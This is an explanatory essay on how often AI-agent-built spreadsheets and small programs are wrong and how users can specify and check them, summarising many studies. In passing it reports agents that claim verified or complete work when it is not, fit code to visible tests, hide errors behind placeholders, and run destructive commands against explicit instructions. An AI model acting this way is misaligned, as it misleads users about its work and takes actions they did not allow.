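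A separate AI system graded the workbooks on many points of layout and clarity, and by that broader standard the best agent passed only 16% of the tasks. The accuracy score is more relevant for someone who only wants correct numbers. A workbook counts as accurate only if every answer matches the experts'. The top agents solved most of the easy tasks. The best agent was accurate 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty and above, and 45% of the time on the hard ones.

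One task required agents to model a company's finances for every day over ten years and answer 130 questions about the results. No single step was difficult, but an agent had to get thousands of connected days right. Only one agent answered all 130 correctly.

Poeltl and colleagues then examined every inaccurate workbook and assigned it a main cause.

| Cause | Share of inaccurate workbooks | Example |
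|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Implementation errors | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers grow past 100% |

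Leaving out the last loan payment is a classic spreadsheet omission, and it belongs to one of the smaller groups. Anyone would notice blank answer cells, but a misreading usually produces a complete workbook with plausible numbers, so it is likely to cause a silent failure.

For the 12 stronger agents, which ran on Claude or GPT models, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the inaccurate workbooks, and problems with building or delivering the spreadsheet model caused 13%. For the other eight agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer errors in building and delivering, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. If this pattern continues, a growing proportion of the errors users face will arise from the request itself as agents improve.

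The compounding formula is a poor fit for agents. At the laboratory error rate of 3.9% per formula, a person who did no checking would get a model with 100 linked formulas completely right about 2% of the time. The best agent scored 45% on the hard tasks, many of which probably need more than 100 formulas. Poeltl and colleagues report no results for people on the same tasks, so the comparison is rough, but agents seem to make far fewer errors per formula.

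For an agent, n is better defined as the number of requirements, including those the user never wrote down. The translator's three pricing rules, for example, leave out whether the minimum fee applies before or after the rush surcharge. A rush job of 200 words comes to 24 at the normal rate. If the program applies the minimum fee of 40 first and then adds the 25% surcharge, the client pays 50. If it adds the surcharge first, the fee is 30, which the minimum raises to 40. An agent could program either version flawlessly. If it had a 2% chance of misunderstanding each requirement, it would have about a 40% chance of misunderstanding at least one in a program with 25. The 2% is illustrative, since there is no established rate per requirement.

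The translator's risk could be lower than the accuracy figures suggest, because most private programs are much simpler than a ten-year financial model. It could also be higher, because the experts repeatedly revised their instructions to remove the ambiguities they noticed, and few people do that before asking an agent for an invoicing program.

Other tests of agents on office work have produced lower scores, but they measure different things. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026), the three best models were 24% to 35% accurate on business tasks that included building, correcting and charting spreadsheets. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) asked agents questions about existing workbooks, and the best model fully met the requirements in 38.3% of attempts. They did not test building spreadsheets, and they chose the tasks from work in which AI models had already failed, so the score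 is bound to be low.

*GDP.xlsx* shows how agents make omission errors. In all four failed attempts that Garre and colleagues analysed, the answer left out evidence that was in the file. In one, an agent had to list rental agreements whose rent might soon change. It missed three that qualified only because of a clause recorded on another sheet, and a filter hid one of the three. Such results go out of date quickly. On the same test, Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro.

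How often errors come from misreading the request, rather than from building the software badly, may also depend on the task. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (March 2026), agents usually picked the right data from a database but then planned the calculation wrongly or made mistakes carrying it out.

### Results for small custom programs

Financial models are specialised work. There is less evidence on the small tools people make for themselves, but it supports the same conclusion.

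In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, each build the same four web applications: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each application had a first version and then three rounds of changes. The researchers wrote down what they expected before the systems produced any code, then checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and at least one from every system.

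Many of these would be easy to overlook. In the image gallery, all three systems saved a user's favourites by their position on the page, so after a reload the hearts could appear on different pictures. The scheduler limited each speaker to one slot. When a later request allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three systems dropped that limit without being asked to. If the translator asked for a discount for regular clients, the rush surcharge could disappear in the same way.

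Twelve programs are a small sample, and the study counts failures without weighing how much they matter. A larger study is of little use as a guide to current agents. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) tested 450 scripts for safety calculations on building sites, written by three small models that are now well out of date. About 85% of the scripts ran, and about 45% of those gave wrong results without any warning. A model had written the requests in the style of managers, foremen and workers, and many left out necessary measurements. Uddin had also told the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing, so some invented numbers were almost inevitable.

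Two case studies follow people building real tools. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a primary-school professor makes an app for managing school trips. The agent made significant mistakes, which she found by testing and had corrected. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a custom app built by a team in which a non-developer did about 80% of the work. After every round, the agent reported that it had verified its code, but the code still contained design and programming mistakes. The team kept testing until it had an app it considers free of bugs.

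An agent's assurance is therefore not a good reason to lower the estimate. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents to a specification. The builders also reported work as complete when their own records contradicted this. They tended to fit their programs to the example cases they could see, and some of the programs looked complete but did not work.

None of these studies measures the chance that a private program is wrong. If a program has more than a handful of rules, a sensible starting assumption is an even chance that it does something its owner didn't intend. This is close to the best agents' results on the harder financial tasks. It also fits the missile-interceptor trial by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which 21 of 48 programs had faults after passing 200 tests. For a program that does one simple and visible thing, such as renaming photos by date, the chance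 is probably much lower.

### How much checking a program deserves

How much checking a program needs depends on how likely an error is, how large the loss could be, and whether anybody could undo it. Even a 50% chance of a fault may be acceptable if the possible loss is small. For example, if Waxman's smoothie calculator were wrong every morning, the worst result would be a breakfast that was too large.

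Auditors have long worked in a similar way. Britain's tax authority had thousands of small-business spreadsheets and too few people to examine them all closely. Powell and colleagues describe its procedure, which let an auditor stop if significant errors seemed unlikely, if their effect would be small, or if a full audit would take too much work.

People don't seem to match their care to the risk on their own. Among the 25 spreadsheets that Powell and colleagues examined, one of the best assigned nurses and doctors to shifts, where staff would almost certainly have noticed a mistake before it did harm. Some of the worst, at a large financial firm, calculated tax liabilities in the billions.

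Two spreadsheet errors show why it matters whether a loss can be undone. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) analyses 121 spreadsheet incidents from 1995 to 2026. In 2003 a trader at the power company TransAlta made a cut-and-paste mistake that misaligned the company's bids for power contracts. The bids were binding, and the company lost $24 million. In 2026 a shifted row in a spreadsheet for distributing school funding led to Sutter County, California, receiving about $105 million instead of the $25 million it was due. The county noticed and returned the extra $80 million.

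The mistakes were very similar, and the Californian one involved more than three times as much money. It did far less damage because somebody could reverse the payment. (The collection consists mostly of severe cases that reached the press, so it cannot show how often spreadsheet errors turn out to be expensive.)

If the user can afford the loss, a check is worth doing when it costs less than the chance of the error multiplied by the loss and by the chance that the check finds the error. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the translator's program omits the rush surcharge. With two rush jobs of 1,000 words a month, the omission costs 60 a month, or 720 if nobody notices for a year, so the expected loss is 72. Working out one rush invoice by hand takes a few minutes and would almost certainly reveal the error, so the check is clearly worth doing. The loss from a silent failure grows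 with every run until somebody notices, so the estimate should cover that whole period, not just one invoice.

Average loss is a poor guide when a single failure could do serious and permanent harm. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing ten years of client files is worse than a small annual fee, even if the average loss is the same. In such cases, the user should assume the program is wrong until there is good evidence that it isn't.

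| | The loss can be undone | The loss can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Look over the results during normal use | Try the program on copies or invented data before the first real use |
| Large loss | Compare its results with independently calculated answers before relying on it, and again after every change | Do all of this, get an independent check of the program, and approve each action by hand |

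The likelihood of an error then moves a program up or down from its place in the table. More checking makes sense if the request contained many conditions, the work follows conventions the user took for granted, or the agent has recently changed something. Less is enough if the program does one thing and a wrong result would be obvious.

Different functions of one program may also need different amounts of checking. If the translator's program gets a total wrong, the translator can usually send a corrected invoice, so moderate testing is enough. If it also emails invoices to clients, it could send one client's prices to another, which can't be undone. If it deletes old files, a fault could destroy the records the translator would need to correct other errors.

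## Stating what the program must do

To check a program, the translator has to compare what it does with what it should do. So far the only record of the latter is the request, which doesn't specify whether the minimum fee or the rush surcharge is applied first. The translator wants the minimum applied first, so that a 200-word rush job costs 50, but the agent's program charges 40.

Anyone who compared this program with the request would find nothing wrong, because the request allows both results. The 40 is wrong only because the translator meant something else. Until the translator writes down what they meant, nobody else can tell the misreading from correct behaviour.

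Ordinary use is unlikely to expose it either. The two versions differ only on rush jobs of up to 333 words, and by at most 10. From 334 words, the normal fee is above the minimum of 40, so both versions charge the same. A translator who tries a rush job of 1,000 words will see the correct fee of 150 with either version.

Agents often fill such gaps with a guess. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. The model found 16,118 such moments, and in 27% of them the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those misreadings, the request had left out something important and the agent had filled it in plausibly but wrongly. One agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate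 pages. The study could only count misreadings that somebody noticed, so it would have missed the translator's 40.

### Knowing the work and knowing how to program

Writing down what an invoice should contain takes knowledge of the work but no programming, and that knowledge seems to matter a good deal when people use agents. The largest body of evidence is Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, in which users made most of the decisions about what to build and left most decisions about how to build it to the agent. To the translator, whether the minimum or the surcharge is applied first is part of what to build, but the agent decided it in passing while writing the code.

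A model read each session and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if they can tell the agent exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Occupation made much less difference. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in 26%.

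The comparison between novices and experts controls for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation. But the model's ratings depended partly on how precisely users worded their instructions, so the result may show that clear instructions help, regardless of what the user knows. The translator, for example, knows the pricing well but still left out the order of two rules.

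Verified success also doesn't mean the program was right. A model judged from the transcript whether the user had got what they wanted, then looked for at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. If the translator tried the 1,000-word rush job, saw 150 and told the agent everything worked, the session could count as a verified success.

Some knowledge of computing may help even people who never look at the code. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students build small web applications through prompts alone. Their results correlated with their writing skill (0.29) and more strongly with their achievement in computer science (0.39). Both correlations are modest, accounting for about 8% and 15% of the variation in results. The students also worked on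 assigned tasks, while most people in Anthropic's data presumably brought problems from their own work, which they knew more about.

### Writing the statement

A statement for the invoicing program fits on half a page.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Client, number of words, whether it is a rush job |
| Output | One invoice per job, showing the fee |
| Rate | 0.12 per word; 1,000 words cost 120 |
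| Minimum | Every job costs at least 40; 200 words cost 40 |
| Rush jobs | Apply the minimum, then add 25%; 1,000 words cost 150 and 200 words cost 50 |
| Exceptions | If the word count is missing or zero, make no invoice and show a message |
| Never | Send an invoice without approval; change an invoice after sending it |

Listing the inputs and outputs is worthwhile because people misunderstand each other even about these. Pickering, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language*, paired up 242 people online. One person in each pair described a small task in prose, and the other used the description to answer test questions. One task was to count the even numbers in a list, and many of those who got it wrong listed the even numbers instead. For the translator, "one invoice per job" matters because a program that makes one invoice per month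 might apply the minimum fee to the whole month's work.

Each rule then needs at least one worked case, with the result calculated by hand. In half of the pairs, Pickering and colleagues gave the person describing the task five examples and asked them to include more in the description. This often improved communication. It also helped the describers themselves, who correctly answered about 0.6 more of the four test questions per task. So a worked case may also show the translator that a rule is less clear than it seemed.

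The translator should also add a case wherever two rules can affect the same result, because one case per rule can miss a fault. The faulty program correctly prices both the 1,000-word rush job, which tests the surcharge, and the 200-word ordinary job, which tests the minimum. Only a job to which both rules apply shows whether the program charges 50 or 40. Three rules make three pairs and ten make 45, although many of those 45 pairs will never apply to the same job in practice.

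The numbers in a worked case also have to give different results under each possible reading of the rule. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools in late 2025 and recorded what went wrong. In one example, a shop was supposed to take 10% off orders over $40, but the agent might take 10% off individual items over $40 instead. A single $50 item costs $45 under either rule, so using it as the worked case wouldn't reveal the mistake. Two items at $30 and $20 would, because together they cost $45 under the right rule and $50 under the wrong one.

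Exceptions are cases in which the normal rules can't produce a sensible result. Leaving them to the agent is risky, since DAPLab found that agents repeatedly hid errors to keep a program running. In one journal application, a button was supposed to summarise the day's entry, but the agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for the access key the feature needed. The feature failed, and the user saw a stock sentence about having had a good day. An invoicing program that hides errors like this might replace a missing word count with zero and bill the minimum fee. The simplest instruction for anything unforeseen is that the program should stop and show a message.

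The last part lists what the program must never do, which people seldom think to say. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested agents on 205 scenarios with requirements that the user would expect but hadn't stated. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, and obviously doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. The best of 16 models met every requirement in only 48.3% of the scenarios. The score was bound to be low because the researchers had discarded any scenario that all their trial models passed, and newer models have since replaced the one that earned it.

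An agent may also ignore a written prohibition. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common complaint, at 38%, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In the more serious cases, it ran destructive commands without authorisation. Most of the broken instructions were about how the agent should work, not what the finished program should do. An approval step that the agent correctly builds into the program applies on every run, but an instruction not to touch old invoices while making changes depends on the agent following it each time.

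### Having the agent restate the rules

Before writing any code, the agent can restate the rules in its own words. This reveals a misreading only if the restatement is specific. For example, "Rush jobs cost 25% more, with a minimum fee of 40" sounds right but is as ambiguous as the original request. The person can learn more by holding back a few of the worked cases and asking the agent for their results. If the agent answers 40 for the 200-word rush job, the person can see that it has misread the rules before there is a program to repair.

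A long restatement is also easy to approve without much thought. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, had 14 programmers add features to a system for managing conference papers. Each did one task with Claude Code, which proposes a written plan, and another with Aporia, which runs on the same model but asks yes/no questions and keeps the answers in a list that the user can edit. Afterwards the programmers described from memory what their programs did. Of the rules they described, they got 12.1% wrong after using Claude Code and 4.7% wrong after using Aporia. One participant wrote that outsiders could see nothing, when they could open the papers. Another realised only while filling in the survey that they had approved the plan too carelessly.

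Even a correct restatement of the rules doesn't show that the program follows them. The teacher in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* specified that her school-trips app should accept only students born after 2013. The agent listed this rule in its summary of the finished app. The app enforced the rule when someone picked a date from the calendar, but it accepted any date typed in, including dates in the future.

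### Having the agent ask questions

The agent can also look for gaps in the statement and ask about them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps, using 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a client, played by another model, only before it started building. For two models, the researchers also tried allowing no questions and supplying the complete requirements at the start. The table gives the share of tasks in which the program passed every test.

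| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Agents did far better when they asked questions, and better still when they had a complete statement of what the program must do. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. The gain from questions is probably smaller for a private program, because the tests required exact input and output formats that an agent often had to learn from the client. The simulated client could also answer every question, whereas a real user may not have decided yet.

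An agent may also misunderstand the client's answers. Li and colleagues questioned the agents separately about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the agents gave wrong answers about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. For another 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent described the requirement correctly but its program failed the tests for it.

Users may have to ask for these questions. In the trial by Kasibatla and colleagues, Claude Code asked questions only occasionally, and participants made about 13 times as many decisions by answering questions when they used Aporia instead. Nine of the 14 participants said that Aporia raised points they hadn't considered, though four found some of its questions irrelevant. However, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results often stopped improving, or got worse, as an agent asked more questions.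 A model trained to ask only relevant questions that the user could answer did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

A good question is one whose answer would change what the program does. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing questions, applies this test. The translator can ask for a list of cases where the written rules allow two different results, with both results worked out. She or he can answer "Should a 200-word rush job cost 40 or 50?" in a few seconds without knowing the code.

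An agent that is sure it has understood a request has no reason to ask for clarification. In experiments by Pickering and colleagues, letting people ask for clarification helped less than providing examples. Someone who wrongly thinks the task is to list the even numbers doesn't know there is anything to clarify. Examples can expose such a mistake even if neither the person making the request nor the agent suspects one.

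### Requirements that nobody mentions

The biggest weakness of a written statement is that it leaves out whatever the user doesn't think to include. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing tests of coding agents, notes that people routinely omit requirements they expect any reader to infer. The translator, for example, probably wouldn't write that two invoices must never have the same number. The paper adds that agents may recognise such a requirement and still skip it, partly because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for anything the tests don't cover.

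People seem to leave out requirements far more often than they state them wrongly. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked 30 novices to write prompts that would reproduce small games and chatbots. The participants could see the games or sample chatbot conversations. Before training, the 15 who were later taught to write requirements left out an average of 5.6 requirements each and stated 0.5 wrongly. After 40 minutes of practice with feedback, they left out 3.2 and stated 0.7 wrongly. Their overall scores rose by 19 percentage points, compared with less than one point for people who took an ordinary course in writing prompts. The translator has no finished program to copy and may well leave out more.

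The specification for the school-trips app left out the rule that a class can go on trips only while it exists, which seemed too obvious to state. As a result, the app let the testers move one class's trip to 2030, and then to the year 1.

Old work can reveal forgotten rules. The translator can check whether the written rules produce the same totals as last year's invoices, including the odd ones. An invoice they can't reproduce points to a missing rule, perhaps an hourly rate for one client or a discount agreed years ago. Old invoices won't reveal the rules needed for situations that have never come up.

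### Updating the statement after each change

Some requirements come up only after work has begun. In the real conversations behind the Upwork tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request appeared in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest appeared later. For a private program, these later requirements are typically requests for changes, made after the user has seen something they don't like.

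According to DAPLab, users describe what they see on the screen, while the agent works on the code behind it, which also affects many things that aren't on the screen. The lab sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, including misapplied business rules, mistakes with stored data, security holes and hidden errors. Agents made more mistakes as a program grew, and sometimes changed one part without updating another that depended on it. Current agents probably do this less often than those the lab tested in November 2025, but the user still can't see which other parts a change has affected.

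The written statement covers those parts too, provided the translator updates it with every request. Suppose the translator asks for a 10% discount for regular clients. If the discount comes off the final price, a 200-word rush job costs 45. If it comes off the word rate before the minimum applies, the job still costs 50. The new rule needs worked cases that combine it with the minimum and with the surcharge. The old cases need to stay, since the agent may also have changed the rules they cover.

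## Checking by reading

Once the translator has a written statement, they can check the invoicing program against it by reading the code, the formulas if the program is a spreadsheet, or the agent's explanation of what it built. Most people prefer to run the program instead. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 researchers' accounts of how they check AI-written code. About 53% ran the code to see whether it worked, 19% read it, and 3% asked the AI to explain it.

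Reading the code can reveal faults that ordinary use won't expose for years, such as charging every client the first client's rate, but the reader may not notice them.

### What readers find and miss

Inspection means reading a program or spreadsheet part by part to find errors. To measure how well it works, researchers usually plant errors and count how many of them people find. Panko reports nine such experiments with spreadsheets, in which more than 1,000 participants found 60% of the errors on average. In experiments with program code, people working alone found only 20% to 40%. For comparison, proofreaders catch about 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of harder ones.

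Some errors are much harder to find than others. In 2004 Anderson had 65 people, who averaged nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience, inspect a spreadsheet with 14 errors, by Panko's count. The detection rate was below 40% for each error in the harder half and below 10% for each of the three hardest. Nobody found all 14. A fuller table of the results lists 15 errors, with detection rates from 58% for the easiest to 2% for the hardest, a year-2000-type date problem.

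The easiest error to find in that table was a formula that left out a variable, although people are usually worst at finding omissions. The missing variable was probably still visible elsewhere on the sheet. According to Panko, people approach a 90% detection rate only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas. They do far worse with faulty logic and long formulas.

Seeded errors may also differ from the ones people make naturally. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 spreadsheets that students had built from a word problem, and gave each one to another student to inspect. The inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. They caught 69% of the errors made in carrying out a correct plan and 48% of the 81 errors in which the plan itself was wrong.

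An agent's misreading of a request is hard to catch by reading its code, because the code can carry out the wrong plan correctly. If the agent thinks the minimum fee applies after the rush surcharge, it will write tidy code that applies them in that order, and nothing in the code will look like a slip.

People can also find an error and still fail to correct it. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, asked 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students to repair a spreadsheet with 42 seeded errors. One formula had two of these errors. It referred to the wrong cell, and it multiplied by four to get a yearly figure, although the right cell already held one. Five of the professionals repaired the formula. Six others changed it but left it wrong, including four who corrected the cell but kept the multiplication.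 It is therefore worth rereading a line for other errors after finding one.

### Experience and thoroughness

The evidence is mixed on whether experienced people find more errors. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, which Panko (2007) describes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, participants found 56% of the errors on average. Qualified accountants found slightly more than business students did. People with more spreadsheet experience finished sooner but found no more errors.

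Bishop and McDaid got a different result. Their professionals corrected 72% of the errors in an average of 28 minutes, compared with 58% in 36 minutes for the students. For errors in formulas, the figures were 79% and 63%. Bishop and McDaid suggest that Galletta's participants, who reported their own expertise, may have misjudged it. But their own study included only 13 professionals, who left more than a quarter of the errors uncorrected.

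Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells each person selected and for how long. The share of cells that people looked at, even for a third of a second, accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. Thoroughness may not explain the whole effect, since skilled people may look at more cells. But people can't correct a formula they never look at, and the number of cells they look at is probably the easiest part of inspection to improve.

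People can look at a faulty formula and still miss the error. One formula warned of overspending above 7,000, although instructions on the sheet set the limit at 70,000. Almost all of the 13 professionals visited the cell exactly twice, but only five (38%) corrected it, all on the first visit, after an average of 14 seconds. Among the students, 58% corrected it. Bishop and McDaid suspect that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't check the number in it.

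Fast reading also finds fewer errors, according to *Thinking is Bad* (2008). The standard method for inspecting code, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, therefore limits a session to about 100 statements and two hours. The code's author usually begins by explaining the requirements and how the program works. Within those limits, even a program of a few hundred lines takes several sessions, and most people who ask an agent for a small tool will not spend that long checking it.

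The quick alternative is to look over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", after the popular remedy that does nothing for a cold. It takes little time and is worth doing first, but Panko found no evidence that it removes many errors, or even the most serious ones. For example, if an invoice that should be for 50 is for 40, the reader may not notice, because both amounts look reasonable.

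### Why a second reader helps less than expected

Suppose a reader has a 60% chance of finding each error. A second reader, working separately with the same chance, finds 60% of what the first one missed. Together they miss 40% of 40%, which is 16% of all errors.

Now suppose that half the errors are easy and half are hard, and that each reader has a 90% chance of finding an easy error and a 30% chance of finding a hard one. The average is still 60%. Together, two readers miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones (70% of 70%), which is 25% of all errors.

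The second reader does worse because the first has already removed most of the easy errors. Out of 100 errors, the first reader leaves about five easy ones and 35 hard ones. The second reader then finds 15 of those 40, or 38%, compared with the first reader's 60%. In general, the share of errors that both readers miss equals the square of the average chance of missing an error, plus the variance of that chance from one error to another. Here that is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. A third reader would reduce the share missed by everyone to 17%, compared with 6% if all errors were equally hard.

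Experiments with groups of three show a similar shortfall. Panko had students inspect a spreadsheet alone, then meet to combine their results and look for more errors. Panko also cites a 1997 experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono that used program code. Bishop and McDaid calculated what every possible group of three students would have found by pooling their corrections without meeting. The last column of the table shows what three independent readers would find if every error were equally hard to find.

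| Experiment | One person | Group of three | Expected if all errors were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, spreadsheet | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Bishop and McDaid, spreadsheet (students) | 58% | 81% | 93% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono, program code | 23% | 44% | 54% |

A real group may also lose time in discussion or defer to its most confident member. The people in Bishop and McDaid's groups didn't work together, so this can't explain their result, and the shortfall must come from differences between the errors.

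Other readers are still useful. In Panko's experiment, the gain came from the errors that individuals had most trouble finding. The translator probably has nobody to ask, though, and rereading the program alone is a poor substitute. None of Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected the spending limit on a second visit. That is only one formula, but someone who has already decided that a line is right has little reason to see it differently later. (Asking a second agent to read the program raises the further problem that it may miss the same errors as the first.)

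### Auditing tools compared with people

Auditing software can also inspect a spreadsheet and flag suspicious cells, such as a number stored as text or a formula that differs from its neighbours. Some tools map how the cells depend on each other. The tools' results range from excellent to almost useless.

Aurigemma and Panko had five students run two tools, Excel's own error checker and Spreadsheet Professional, on the same 44 student spreadsheets that people had inspected. The students already knew where the 97 errors were and only had to say whether each tool had usefully flagged each one. In 970 judgments, they recorded five useful flags, a rate of about 0.5%, and all five came from the same student.

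In 2001, however, Nixon and O'Hara tested several tools on a company spreadsheet with 17 seeded errors, and the best two found 84% and 80%. In Anderson's experiment, the tools averaged 27%, compared with 37% for people, but tools and people were good at finding different errors. The tools scored 82% on a number stored as text, which only 15% of people noticed. They scored 9% on a formula that did its operations in the wrong order, which 57% of people noticed.

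Tests with seeded errors probably overstate how well the tools work, because people who plant errors tend to choose kinds that are easy to define, and those are the kinds software can look for. Most errors in the student spreadsheets were wrong plans, and a formula that follows a wrong plan often looks normal.

Powell, Baker and Lawson's audit of 50 working spreadsheets used no seeded errors, and the tools still found 80% of the errors identified. But the auditors ran the tools first, so reading could add only errors the tools had missed. The audit may also have missed many errors, so the tools' true detection rate is unknown.

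A checking tool can do harm if people assume that no warnings means no errors. Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing spreadsheets*, showed a planned tool to eight auditors at a Dutch firm. Five liked its map of the spreadsheet's structure, while half were doubtful about its risk warnings. Yet one auditor explained the colour coding by saying, "When you see a sheet that is green, then it will be correct." Software that checks program code has the same limit. It can detect that a program calculates a value and never uses it, but it can't determine that the program should add the 25% the translator charges for rush jobs.

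### Readers who do not know code

The people in these experiments could at least read what they were checking. Someone who can't read code has to rely on the agent's explanation, and may not be able to judge that explanation even if they know the subject.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, surveyed ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. The AI model Llama-3.1-70B had written programs to answer eight questions about 27 weeks of sales at an invented television company. Participants saw a plain-language description of the methods and results, but not the code. Virk and Liu corrected the descriptions by hand where they didn't match what the programs did.

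Every analysis had at least one flaw, and many of the flaws took no technical knowledge to recognise. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays.

Virk and Liu took several steps to make participants careful. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it. They earned $8, and the three who did best got another $6.

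Even so, the participants found none of the flaws consistently. Only one person noticed many of them, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Half noticed the single price, but most overlooked the holidays, although they worked in marketing or sales. They were better at objecting to what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out. They also often discussed a method in general terms without examining its steps. Technical language didn't stop them altogether, since 72% of the 79 flaws they identified involved technical content. But some objections were mistaken, and some participants were satisfied with a flawed answer.

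A second survey, with 18 people, tested two ways of helping. One divided the explanation into clear steps, and the other also listed two alternatives to each step, such as a different way of measuring how well a sales forecast fitted.

| Explanation | People who noticed that the AI had tried only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
| Clear steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

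This was the only flaw for which clear steps alone made a substantial difference. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws by a wide margin, but on three others they found fewer than people who saw only the steps. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. Where the alternatives helped, the flaws people found weren't directly related to them, so the lists may simply have made people think harder. Virk and Liu treat these results as early evidence. With nine or ten people per version, even the gap between five in ten and eight in nine could be due to chance.

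The model is also old, and a current agent would probably avoid some of its cruder mistakes. But the surveys tested the readers more than the model, and if people miss crude mistakes, they are unlikely to do better with subtle ones.

The translator knows what a rush job should cost, which is an advantage over the participants, who were judging unfamiliar statistics for a company that didn't exist. Virk and Liu accept that people might find more errors in their usual work. But nobody corrects the explanations the translator's agent gives, and the program may not do what they describe, as with the age rule in the school-trips app.

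### Newer studies of people checking agents

More recent studies use stronger agents but mostly test people with some technical background. They suggest that what people look for matters more than how long the agent's account is.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web. Each person used three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a written account linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the three formats, so the comparison is rough.

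People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The same mistake is easy to make with the invoicing program. An explanation such as "I calculated each fee, then applied the minimum and the rush surcharge" sounds reasonable whether the program charges 40 or 50 for a 200-word rush job.

Assumptions can be hard to spot even when they change the result. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, people asked the agent to compare prices for annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one, and only three of the six people noticed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later built an interface that lists requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but judged only 77% of answers correctly,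 compared with 73% without it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python functions that an agent had written. Some contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The participants, who all had at least basic knowledge of Python, could read and change the code, try it out and question the agent. They repaired the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. Beginners repaired it in 17% of cases, intermediate programmers in 39% and advanced programmers in 57%. Experience with agents made no difference.

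In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but in 23 cases what they did was too general to help, such as running the given example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. One function was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Looking at a cancelled charge would not have revealed the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero.

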